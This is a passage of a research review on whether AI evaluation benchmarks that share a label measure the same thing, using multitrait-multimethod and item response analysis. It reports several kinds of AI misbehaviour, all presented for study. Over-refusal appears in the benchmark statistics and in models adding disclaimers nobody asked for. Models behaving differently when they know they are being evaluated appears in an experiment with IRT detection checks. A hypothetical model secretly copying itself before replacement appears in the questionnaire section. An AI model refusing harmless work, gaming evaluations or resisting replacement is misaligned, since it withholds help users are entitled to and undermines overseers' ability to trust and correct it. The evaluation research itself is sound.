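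The correlation between fairness and maximizing almost disappears across methods, but a developer who saw only the multiple-choice scores in this matrix would find a correlation of 0.60 and might conclude that fair systems are also maximizers. Campbell and Fiske describe a real case in which researchers measured attitudes towards fathers, bosses and peers among 57 people. In interviews, attitudes towards fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, which looked like evidence for a general attitude towards authority. When one of these attitudes was measured by interview and the other by a checklist of descriptive words, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.19. Even the two measures of attitude towards the boss didn't correlate with each other (−0.10).

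### Splitting a score into parts

Comparing averages gives only a rough idea of how much each influence matters. Later researchers tried to estimate the parts directly with confirmatory factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations. In the standard factor model,

score = a × (attribute factor) + m × (method factor) + error.

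If all the quantities are scaled to have a variance of 1, a² is the share of variation in scores that comes from the attribute, m² is the share from the method, and the rest is error. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* sets out the assumption behind this division, which is that attributes, methods and errors are uncorrelated with one another. Attributes may still be correlated among themselves, and so may methods. Call these two correlations φ and ψ. For simplicity, suppose that every test has the same a and m. The factor model then predicts that

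- tests with the same attribute but different methods correlate at a² + m²ψ
- tests with the same method but different attributes correlate at a²φ + m²
- tests that share neither correlate at a²φ + m²ψ.

In the invented matrix, these three quantities average 0.375, 0.575 and 0.125. This gives three equations in four unknowns, so many solutions fit equally well. The table shows the two extremes, assuming neither φ nor ψ is negative.

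| Assumption | Attribute share | Method share | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| the methods are unrelated (ψ = 0, φ = 0.33) | 37.5% | 45% | 17.5% |
| the attributes are unrelated (φ = 0, ψ = 0.22) | 25% | 57.5% | 17.5% |

Method outweighs attribute in both rows, so we can safely conclude that it has the larger share. But we can't determine the attribute's exact share, because the data fit 25%, 37.5%, and anything in between equally well. Statisticians call such a model "not identified". Adding more attributes and methods wouldn't solve the problem as long as every test has the same a and m, because one can always move some variance from the attributes to the methods and adjust φ and ψ to compensate.

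Real tests differ in how strongly they reflect their attribute and their method, and the calculation can use these differences to separate the two. A matrix with two attributes and two methods is still too small, since it has six correlations and ten unknowns. With three of each, there are 36 correlations and 24 unknowns, but the solution is still nearly arbitrary if the tests are nearly alike in a and m. The computer's search may then fail to converge on an answer, or it may converge on an impossible one, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1.

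These failures are common. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted the standard factor model to 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 from simulated data. The model gave a proper solution for only 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones, and it did worst with small matrices and small samples. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* reports estimation problems with 17 of 18 published matrices. In its simulations, a trivial error in a single assumption was enough to cause them. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, trace some failures to a mismatch between the factor model and the study's design. Raters drawn at random from a pool are interchangeable, for example, while a self-rating and a teacher's rating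 are different in kind, so the two designs need different factor models.

One popular alternative drops the method factors. It lets the errors of tests that share a method correlate, but assumes that different methods are unrelated, as in the first row of the table above. Marsh and Bailey got proper solutions with this version for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. But if the methods are related, the model counts some of their effect as agreement about the attribute, and would give 37.5% where the true figure might be 25%. This bias may often be tolerable, because Marsh and Bailey found this version more accurate on simulated data even when both versions gave proper solutions.

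Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that experts still don't agree on which factor model to use. As a compromise, they propose that researchers use several items per test to estimate the correlations without measurement error, then apply Campbell and Fiske's original criteria to those correlations and check the differences for statistical significance. This approach doesn't give the exact shares of variance, but an evaluator loses little, because those shares depend heavily on which assumptions were used to make the calculation work.

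### What psychologists found

In the matrices Campbell and Fiske collected, method effects were usually larger than attribute effects. Their search wasn't exhaustive, but they didn't deliberately pick bad examples, and the unpublished studies they knew of were no better. Some of the best data were ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits, made by the trainees themselves, their teammates and staff. Even there, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at only 0.46 for assertiveness and 0.14 for "unshakable poise". Self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more strongly with teammates' ratings of talkativeness (0.48) than with their ratings of assertiveness.

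Another matrix came from tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each with questions in words and questions in pictures. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance came from a general factor that raised all four scores, 21.5% from the form of the question and only 11.5% from the subject. Campbell and Fiske warn that the general factor is ambiguous. It may be a real ability, if people with workshop experience know more about both subjects, or it may just be skill at taking tests. The general factor could therefore include further effects of subject or form, so the other two figures are minimums.

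The longest dispute concerns assessment centres, where employers watch job candidates do several exercises, such as a group discussion, a role play and a simulated pile of office paperwork. After each exercise, assessors rate the candidate on dimensions such as planning and communication. The dimensions are the attributes and the exercises are the methods. In 1982, Sackett and Dreher found that the ratings grouped by exercise instead of by dimension (recounted in Lance, Lambert and colleagues, 2004, *Revised estimates of dimension and exercise variance components*). A candidate's planning and communication scores from one role play tend to resemble each other more than planning scores from two different exercises do. Dozens of later studies found similar results, despite many attempts to design assessment centres that avoid the problem.

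In 2001 Lievens and Conway analysed 34 matrices and estimated that dimensions and exercises each accounted for 34% of the variance, which seemed to overturn the finding that exercises dominate. Lance and colleagues objected that the estimate came from a factor model that treats methods, here the exercises, as unrelated. People who do well in one exercise usually do well in others, so this assumption was probably false and would have inflated the share for dimensions. Lance and colleagues reanalysed the same matrices and five more, and concluded that exercises do dominate.

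Their own choice of model also influenced the result. The standard factor model gave acceptable solutions for only two of the data sets, so for most of the others they used a version with a single general performance factor and no separate dimensions. That version can't represent anything about planning that communication doesn't share. The two teams reached different conclusions from largely the same correlations, mainly because each needed some simplifying assumption to get an answer.

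Newer work avoids part of this problem by splitting the variance as generalizability theory does. *What Do Assessment Center Ratings Reflect?* combines 19 samples with 4,963 candidates. The largest sources of variance were candidates' overall performance and their performance in particular exercises. The shares varied substantially between assessment centres, which Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues also found in *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers*. They got better results for dimensions by merging narrow ones into a few broad ones. *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* cites a 2006 analysis in which exercise effects were only slightly larger than dimension effects. So exercises usually matter at least as much as dimensions, but no single figure would be a sensible default for a new test, especially one for AI systems.

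### Whether behaviour differs by exercise

Some psychologists reply that an exercise effect isn't an error. A candidate may be persuasive in a one-to-one role play and hardly speak in a group. Accurate assessors would then give that candidate different communication scores in the two exercises, which would make the matrix look bad.

Several facts support this reply. Lance and colleagues note that assessment centres are among the better predictors of job performance, which would be odd if the ratings were mostly distortion. *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (2022) cites a median reliability of 0.90 for the ratings, although dimensions contribute little to the ratings. Lievens, in *Trying to Understand the Different Pieces of the Construct Validity Puzzle*, tested the idea more directly by varying the performances. Psychologists, managers and students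 rated candidates who behaved either consistently or inconsistently across exercises, and who performed either differently or similarly across dimensions. The ratings met the criteria for only one type of candidate, and not with every type of assessor. They therefore depend on both the candidate's behaviour and the assessor's skill.

The reply does not explain as well why different dimensions get such similar ratings within one exercise. A candidate may do everything well in the group discussion, or the assessor may form one impression and let it influence every rating, as Thorndike suspected. An evaluator of AI systems can separate these possibilities more easily than an employer can. In the invented matrix, one rater judged both fairness and maximization in the dialogues, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.55. Suppose the developer instead has two raters judge the same dialogues,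 one for fairness only and the other for maximization only. If the correlation falls to about 0.15, most of the original correlation came from the rater. If it stays near 0.55, it comes from the dialogues themselves or from an error that both raters make, which is a real possibility when both are AI models.

If it comes from the dialogues, the developer has learned that systems behave differently in conversation and in multiple choice. Whether to call that a method effect depends on what the developer wants to know. Campbell and Fiske accept that a response habit one tester wants to remove can be the trait another wants to measure. Marsh and colleagues go further and give traits and methods equal standing. Their example uses data from 18,047 schoolchildren, with attributes such as interest and achievement as the traits and school subjects in place of methods. The same attribute in two subjects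 correlated at 0.43 on average, only 0.04 higher than different attributes in the same subject. The usual reading would call that a large method effect, but a pupil can really like biology, do well in it and want to continue with it while disliking physics. A system that is fair in dialogues and unfair in multiple choice may be a similar case, and a company that sells a chatbot should care mainly about the dialogues.

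### Attempts with language technology

Fully crossed studies have always been rare. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, attributes this to the effort of measuring every trait with every method and the lack of a single number for judging whether a test is valid. Evaluators of AI can give a system thousands of items overnight, so effort should be less of an obstacle for them, but most attempts so far use only part of the method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, adapts the method's criteria to compare 56 existing benchmarks, which nobody designed as a crossed set.

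Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, offer a proposal without data. They represent a system's answers as points in a space and redefine nine existing measures as distances or widths in it. Two of these measures are how far the answers move when someone rewords the question and how far they move when someone translates it. The proposal arranges the measures in a grid, with attributes (alignment, pluralism and robustness) as rows and ways of changing the prompt as columns. If a system's answers shift a lot with translation but hardly at all with rewording, Sakhawat and colleagues would attribute the instability to language and not to the system in general.

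This is a sensible way to plan a study, but the grid's cells contain the names of measures, not correlations, and Sakhawat and colleagues tested no systems. They describe the underlying dimensions as independent, yet cite a correlation of −0.41 between political slant and pluralism, which belong to different dimensions. They allow that independent dimensions can be correlated in practice, so it is hard to see what result would count against the framework.

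Two other papers supply data, though both apply the matrix to people or their writing rather than to AI systems. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two automated methods of building psychological profiles from text. Scores for the same trait correlated at 0.06 on average and 0.12 at most. Because different traits also had low correlations, the paper concludes that neither method systematically confuses one trait with another. That conclusion is too generous, because low correlations between different traits are evidence of discrimination only if the correlations for the same trait are higher. Two random number generators would produce a similar matrix.

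*EviDial* (2026) has a much better result. It compares yes-or-no judgments made under five protocols about whether each of nine depression symptoms could be assessed. Judgments of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.738, while judgments of different symptoms under the same protocol correlated at 0.309. Here the attribute clearly matters more than the method, unlike in most of psychology. *EviDial* warns that these correlations don't establish validity. The correlation across protocols may also be high because the five protocols are more alike than an interview and a checklist are.

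The EviDial data also show how a general factor can inflate every correlation. The same-symptom correlation was higher in the Chinese-language part than in the English part (0.84 against 0.55), but so was the correlation between different symptoms (0.51 against 0.05). The gap between same-symptom and different-symptom correlations is a better sign that the protocols tell symptoms apart, and it is larger in English (0.49 against 0.33). The two parts also differ in their sources and instruments, so language may not be the cause.

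More capable AI systems tend to do better on most tests, so their scores are likely to share a strong general factor. Suppose capability added 0.3 to every correlation in the invented matrix. The fairness tests would then correlate at 0.60, which many evaluators would accept as good agreement, but this would still be only about 0.18 higher than the correlation between tests that share nothing. One remedy is to subtract each participant's average before correlating the scores. In EviDial, this lowered the same-symptom figure to 0.620 and the different-symptom figure to −0.069. However, the subtraction itself pushes down correlations between attributes. If the matrix contained only fairness and maximization, subtracting each system's average within a format would make the two scores exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. The remedy therefore needs a good number of attributes, preferably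 including some that have little to do with capability.

There may also be too few systems to correlate. EviDial covers more than 500 people, whereas *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) builds its matrix from 25 AI models, which makes its correlations imprecise. On a standard test, the difference between F1's correlations with F2 and with M1 would be significant only with more than 50 systems. Factor models need even more. Marsh and Bailey cite a recommendation of at least 100 cases, preferably 200, and think even that may be too few for a matrix of this kind. Versions of one model also tend to behave alike, so 25 models may amount to fewer than 25 independent cases.

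The methods in that study are also fairly similar. Its matrix compares a new questionnaire that AI models fill in about themselves with an older personality questionnaire written for people. A model that tends to agree with flattering statements could score similarly on both without having the trait. The study's comparison with behaviour is more informative, since people rated 2,500 of the models' responses to other prompts. The study uses human rather than AI raters as its main standard because AI raters also work through text and might share the models' biases.

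### Attributes made of several parts

Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for why two tests of an attribute might hardly correlate. Both methods may be poor, one of them may measure something else, or the attribute may be "not a functional unity". In the last case, better tests wouldn't help, because there is no single tendency that both could detect.

Fairness may well be like this. Suppose the multiple-choice test checks whether a system gives the same answer whoever is asking, and the judged dialogues check whether every group gets equally useful help. The two tests then differ in both their format and the part of fairness they measure, so a developer can't tell from the correlation of 0.30 alone whether the format is responsible. The low figure doesn't discredit either test, because the parts of an index need not correlate for the index to be useful, as with income and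 schooling in an index of socioeconomic status.

The solution is to give each part its own row and test it by both methods. The table shows two invented results that could lie behind the same 0.30:

| Pair of tests | If the parts differ | If the method matters |
|---|---|---|
| equal treatment: multiple choice and dialogues | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| equally useful help: multiple choice and dialogues | 0.65 | 0.35 |
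| both parts, multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| both parts, dialogues | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| equal treatment by multiple choice, useful help in dialogues | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the middle column, each part is measured well, and the developer should report two scores instead of one. In the right-hand column, the scores depend on the formats, and splitting fairness into parts would help little. With maximization included, this design needs six tests instead of four. If two evaluators have each written one test of "fairness," each would also have to write a test of the other's definition.

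## How often do AI benchmarks with the same label agree?

Few AI benchmarks belong to a crossed design, but many have the same label, so researchers can still check whether they rank models alike. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed, while those for the same safety attribute, such as refusal or bias, often didn't.

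### How the benchmarks got their labels

Benchmarks don't have standard labels, so Desai and colleagues copied the phrase each benchmark's authors used to describe what it measures, then grouped similar phrases. For benchmarks in HELM, a large public collection, they used HELM's categories where it had them. This gave them 17 capability benchmarks under four labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and 39 safety benchmarks under seven (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour). Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests.

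These labels are broad. Of the phrases the study quotes for the refusal group, only SORRY-Bench's mentions refusal. HarmBench's is about red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), and XSafety's is about 14 "safety issues". The "unsafe behaviour" label covers both a test of sycophancy and a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Some of the disagreement within a label may therefore come from the grouping, and the benchmarks' developers might not have expected them to agree.

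The researchers excluded eight benchmarks before the main analysis, leaving 48. Four of the eight were saturated, meaning that the best model beat the median one by less than 5% of the scale. The other four show that two evaluators can get different rankings even from the same benchmark. On these, the researchers and HELM ranked the same three models in a different order, mostly because of formatting. On bAbI, for example, the researchers told models to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items ask for a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models failed all 52.

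### Agreement within a label and between labels

Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks. Among pairs with the same label, the average correlation was 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. Correlations within the refusal, safety detection and bias labels varied widely and were often near or below zero.

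The study plots these correlations without counting how many fall below a given level, but another of its results sets an upper limit on agreement between bias benchmarks. Several of these benchmarks score gender and race bias separately. On average, the correlation between one benchmark's scores for different kinds of bias was 0.72 higher than the correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same kind. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the second average must be 0.28 or less.

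Chance explains part of the spread. If two benchmarks were unrelated, 53 independent models would give a correlation between about −0.27 and 0.27 in 95% of cases, and models from one family are not independent. A single pair near zero could therefore have a modest true correlation. Chance is a worse explanation for the gap between safety and capability, which appeared both among models released before October 2024 (0.21) and among later ones (0.38). The newest models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, are no longer the best available, but these results don't suggest that the problem is fading.

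Capability benchmarks have the opposite weakness. Apart from summarization, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. The tests agree with each other, but they fail Campbell and Fiske's criteria for discrimination. If a model ranks first on three "reasoning" benchmarks, a developer learns that the model is strong, but not much about its reasoning in particular.

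A likely cause is a general factor behind most of the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed Open LLM Leaderboard results and found that the dominant factor in a conventional factor analysis appeared to represent model size. Kearns then built a model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. This model removed that factor and fitted the data better. Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their correlations, and suggest that future work should. Doing so would probably reduce the agreement among capability benchmarks.

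### One trait or two

Two benchmarks can give similar overall rankings even if models differ in which items they pass, so Desai and colleagues also compared responses item by item. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. In its simplest version, each AI model has one number for its level on some trait, θ, and each item has one number for its difficulty, b. The probability that the model passes the item is

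P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model whose level, θ, equals an item's difficulty passes that item half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 27% of the time. Unlike a plain pass rate, θ adjusts for item difficulty, so evaluators can compare models that answered different items.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each. They hid 20% of the responses and used each version to predict them. Suppose a model passes 90% of the items on one refusal benchmark and 30% of equally difficult items on another. A single θ would predict about 60% for both, which is too low for the first and too high for the second, while separate θs could predict both correctly. If the benchmarks measure the same trait, the second θ should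 barely improve the predictions.

The table shows how much the second trait improved the predictions, measured by the chance that a passed response gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a failed one. This chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from a second trait |
|---|---|
| both knowledge | 0.002 |
| both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| one reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
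| same capability label, average | 0.012 |
| both refusal | 0.021 |
| same safety label, average | 0.032 |
| one refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

All these gains are small, but the bottom row, which pairs refusal with over-refusal benchmarks, gives a sense of scale. Those two kinds of benchmark tend to rank models in opposite orders, with an average rank correlation of −0.42, because a model that refuses more harmful requests tends to refuse more harmless ones too. Two safety benchmarks with the same label gain, on average, about half as much from a second trait as a refusal and an over-refusal benchmark do. Pairs of refusal benchmarks gain less than that average, so they have more in common than their rankings alone might suggest. The analysis covers only the 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail items and assumes that each one measures a single trait, which Desai and colleagues expect to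 be false for some of them.

Low correlations don't necessarily mean that safety benchmarks are badly made, since an attribute such as bias may have several parts that need not go together. Loose definitions, which Bean and colleagues found to be common in their review, *Measuring What Matters*, probably also contribute to low correlations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to the share of responses that pass or fail, and only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a failure on a refusal benchmark made up mostly of requests for insults would count the same as a failure on one made up mostly of requests for weapons.

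### Shared formats

The ceiling of 0.28 for bias is also evidence of a method effect, because scores from the same benchmark agreed even when they concerned different groups. To test for such effects more generally, Desai and colleagues estimated how strongly a shared label and a shared format each predict the correlation between two benchmarks, using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free text that has to match a set answer, and free text that an AI rater scores. Label and format both predicted the correlation, but format had the larger coefficient, at 0.275 against 0.138.

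When they distinguished only between AI raters and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for the label fell slightly below zero. This result is less convincing than it looks, because "format" is then almost the same variable as "safety or capability". None of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks uses an AI rater, while all the refusal benchmarks do except the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench. Reasoning benchmarks tend to agree with comprehension benchmarks anyway, but because these pairs have different labels and the same format, the analysis attributes their agreement to format.

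The multiple-choice part of SG-Bench produced model rankings closer to those from other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those from the refusal benchmarks with AI raters. The bias comparison is even stronger evidence, because each of its benchmarks covers several groups, as a crossed design requires. Which AI rater is used seems to matter less than whether one is used. When the researchers rescored four benchmarks with Llama 3.3 70B instead of Qwen3-30B, all their main results held.

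### Safety scores that follow capability

In 2024 Ren and colleagues reported that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer could mistake a general improvement in capability for an improvement in safety. Desai and colleagues cite that finding and show that it depends on the safety attribute being measured. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety attributes, but the difference averaged only 0.04, ignoring the signs of the correlations. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal did not follow this pattern.

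On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tend to get worse safety scores. This is almost inevitable for WMDP, one of the benchmarks in the unsafe behaviour group. It consists of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security, and a model that answers them correctly has knowledge that could help an attacker. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. A model can therefore look safe on WMDP because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

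BBQ is a more consequential case because developers rely on it. It is a set of questions about short scenes that may lead a model to use a stereotype. In one, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The release documents for GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 included BBQ accuracy but no other bias results from the benchmarks in that study.

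However, bias benchmarks agree so little with each other that almost any test that depends somewhat on ability could look closer to reasoning than to bias in this comparison. But the content of the items supports the same conclusion, and the method doesn't relabel every benchmark. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, stayed clearly closer to its own label than to any of three capability labels.

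Another fairness test in the study, from DecodingTrust, may penalize knowledge. A model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details that include race and gender, and loses points if its predictions differ between groups (a test of demographic parity). A model that knows more about actual inequality may make more accurate predictions and get a worse fairness score. That could explain why these scores correlate negatively with knowledge, and more strongly than they do with bias. An evaluator who used only BBQ and one who used only this test could both report on "bias" while partly reporting scores that correlate with ability in opposite directions.

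### Eight safety benchmarks, three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked at fewer benchmarks with more models. The team, which includes two researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Their version of item response theory adds a number, a, for how sharply an item separates models above its difficulty from models below it:

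P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 62% of the time if the item's discrimination, a, is 0.5, and 95% of the time if a is 3. Passing means giving the response the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal.

The researchers estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They kept three factors, and the table shows which benchmarks belong to each.

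| Benchmark | Label | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | harm refusal | AI rater | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | harm refusal | AI rater | refusal strictness |
| AHB | harm refusal | AI rater | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | over-refusal | AI rater | refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | harm refusal | classifier | truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | similarity to reference answers | truthfulness |
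| AdvBench | harm refusal | search for set phrases | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | contextual harm | search for set phrases | contextual harm |

Five of these benchmarks have the label "harm refusal", which makes ten pairs. Both benchmarks belong to the same factor in only three of those pairs. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree very well, with a correlation of 0.89. But Do-Not-Answer belongs to the same factor as a truthfulness test, and that truthfulness factor is practically unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01). AdvBench also belongs to a different factor, but that factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

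The factors are named for the benchmarks' content, but the grouping also matches the scoring methods exactly. Every benchmark on the first factor is scored by an AI rater, the two on the second by other kinds of automatic scoring, and both on the third by a search for set phrases. Eight benchmarks are too few to tell whether content or scoring method explains the grouping. Rescoring the AdvBench responses with an AI rater would help. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal factor, the scoring method would explain why it had been separate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of patterns in the data, not necessarily validated attributes.

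OR-Bench-Hard uses an AI rater, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do, but its scores correlate with theirs at between −0.67 and −0.77. Scoring is therefore a poor explanation for the negative correlation. A real trade-off is more plausible, especially as Desai and colleagues found the same negative relationship with other benchmarks.

The third factor is also less certain than the first two. One variant of the standard test for the number of factors retained only two. One criterion that penalizes complexity also retained two when the researchers analysed individual items instead of whole benchmarks. In that analysis, adding a second factor improved the log-likelihood of responses from unseen models by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, so the gains give no clear cutoff for the number of factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion, which is enough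 to show that a single safety score is inadequate.

The two studies share four benchmarks, or versions of them: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench and TruthfulQA. They agree about refusal and over-refusal but classify TruthfulQA differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues count it as a safety test and compare a model's free-text answers with reference answers. Desai and colleagues use a multiple-choice version and, following HELM, label it "knowledge". Each study could be right about the version it used. Neither can show whether honesty tests agree with one another, because TruthfulQA is the only one they include, and only Desai and colleagues test sycophancy, with a single benchmark.

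Refusal looks more coherent in the smaller study, where the three benchmarks on the main factor are fairly similar. The larger study's ten refusal scores include a multiple-choice test, deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, and requests in German, French and Spanish. A developer can probably expect two refusal benchmarks to agree if both put harmful requests to a model directly and have an AI rater judge the responses, but the shared label alone is not enough reason to expect agreement.

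Opposed benchmarks also make averages hard to interpret. The mean correlation among all eight benchmarks is only 0.10. Among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard it is −0.18, but reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises it to 0.78. With those scores reversed, the average of the three consistently measures strictness, and a model that refused everything would rank first. The ordinary average rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, as most people would want, but the two partly cancel out, so models that behave very differently can get the same score.

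### Shorter tests and audits

Item response theory also shows that an item provides the most information about a model with an even chance of passing it. The information is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. An item with a = 2 therefore provides 1 unit when P is 50% but only 0.19 when P is 95%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each item based on a model's previous responses and needed only about ten to recover the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. A developer could run such a short test after every change in training. It would still measure whatever the full benchmark measures, so shortening a benchmark doesn't make it agree with another evaluator's.

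Another use is to detect models that behave differently when tested, which could make evaluators disagree if a model recognized one test and not another. A model that passes difficult items while failing easy ones has an improbable pattern of responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on certain items. A check for improbable patterns flagged at least 90% of the selective runs, but also flagged 10% of normal models. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which a model was cautious throughout, because such a model just looks like a stricter one. Comparing θ with the same model's earlier level caught most of the rest. All of these models were following a prompt, and one that had learned in training to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

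### Disagreement inside one benchmark

Even a single benchmark may combine several attributes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of those four, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which leaves little room for models to differ. Only HarmBench, where models averaged 67%, had scores that varied enough to study.

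Stewart and colleagues tested whether one trait could account for how 81 models responded to 398 HarmBench items. When they used one trait to predict responses they had withheld, the log-loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.470. It fell to 0.258 when they used three traits, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

That comparison exaggerates the case for three traits. When Stewart and colleagues kept one trait but gave the weakest models some minimum chance of passing each item, the error fell to 0.322, closing about 70% of the gap. The remaining gap is about ten times the variation between repeated runs, so one trait seems too few. They also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall level of refusal. The two groups differed on a handful of items, but these differences largely disappeared when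 the researchers matched models within each kind of request.

The copyright items may account for much of this, because reciting a protected text is a different kind of wrong from explaining how to make a weapon. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list 296 items for HarmBench, about as many as remain without the copyright items. If they left those items out, the two teams' "HarmBench" scores come from different tests.

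### Questionnaires and behaviour

Test formats differ most when one evaluator asks a model what it would do and another watches what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about what it would do provide little evidence about AI agents, models connected to tools and memory so that they can act.

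One example is a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire would describe the situation in a paragraph and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. An agent would come across the same news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it anything. It could also take many small steps, see the results and change its plan. For the questionnaire to be valid, a model's answers have to match what it does as an agent, despite these differences.

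Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. They describe their evidence as preliminary, and some of it isn't really about values. For example, they cite a model with tools that correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about dates, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools. This shows that tools make a model more capable, but it doesn't show that they change what the model is inclined to do. And if every model became more compliant as an agent by the same amount, a questionnaire could still identify the safest one.

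The available evidence on rankings is discouraging, though. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras wrote a questionnaire about habits that AI models actually have, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Across the models, its scores correlated with people's ratings of the models' behaviour at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The questionnaire's reliability was at least 0.93 on every scale, and correcting for noise in the human ratings still left the correlations near zero on four of the five scales. The partial exception was verbosity, at 0.40.

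On one scale, responsiveness, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with AI ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings. An evaluator who checked it only against AI ratings would have concluded that it worked fairly well.

Other studies find similar gaps. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares models' ratings of themselves with their choices in concrete situations. The relationship within individual models was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative, so the more strongly a model endorsed a statement, the less it tended to act accordingly. *AgentHabit* (2026) had 14 models carry out everyday tasks as agents, which is closer to real use. The researchers also asked each model to pick its typical behaviour on 23 points, ten times each with the options shuffled, and the answers only partly matched what the models most often did.

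Some of these gaps may arise because the questionnaire and the behavioural test cover different content. *STONIC* (2026) describes a design that rules this out by using the same statements twice. A model first rates its agreement with each statement separately, then has to choose between them, and the evaluator checks whether the choices follow from the ratings.

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour on the same traits. Behaviour also varied with register, or style of language. Scores from two halves of the behavioural items agreed closely (0.93), but the correlation between the same model's behaviour in different registers averaged 0.76 and fell as low as 0.37. Two evaluators who both observe behaviour could therefore disagree if one writes its scenarios as casual messages and the other as formal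 requests.

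## What happens when several organizations evaluate the same models?

In most of the benchmark studies, a single team ran every test. When separate organizations evaluate the same models, they also bring their own software, raters and commercial interests. The main real cases differ in how much the evaluators shared:

| Case | Models | Items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | same six | each company's own | each company's own |
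| national institutes, first exercise | same one | same benchmarks | same metrics, different settings |
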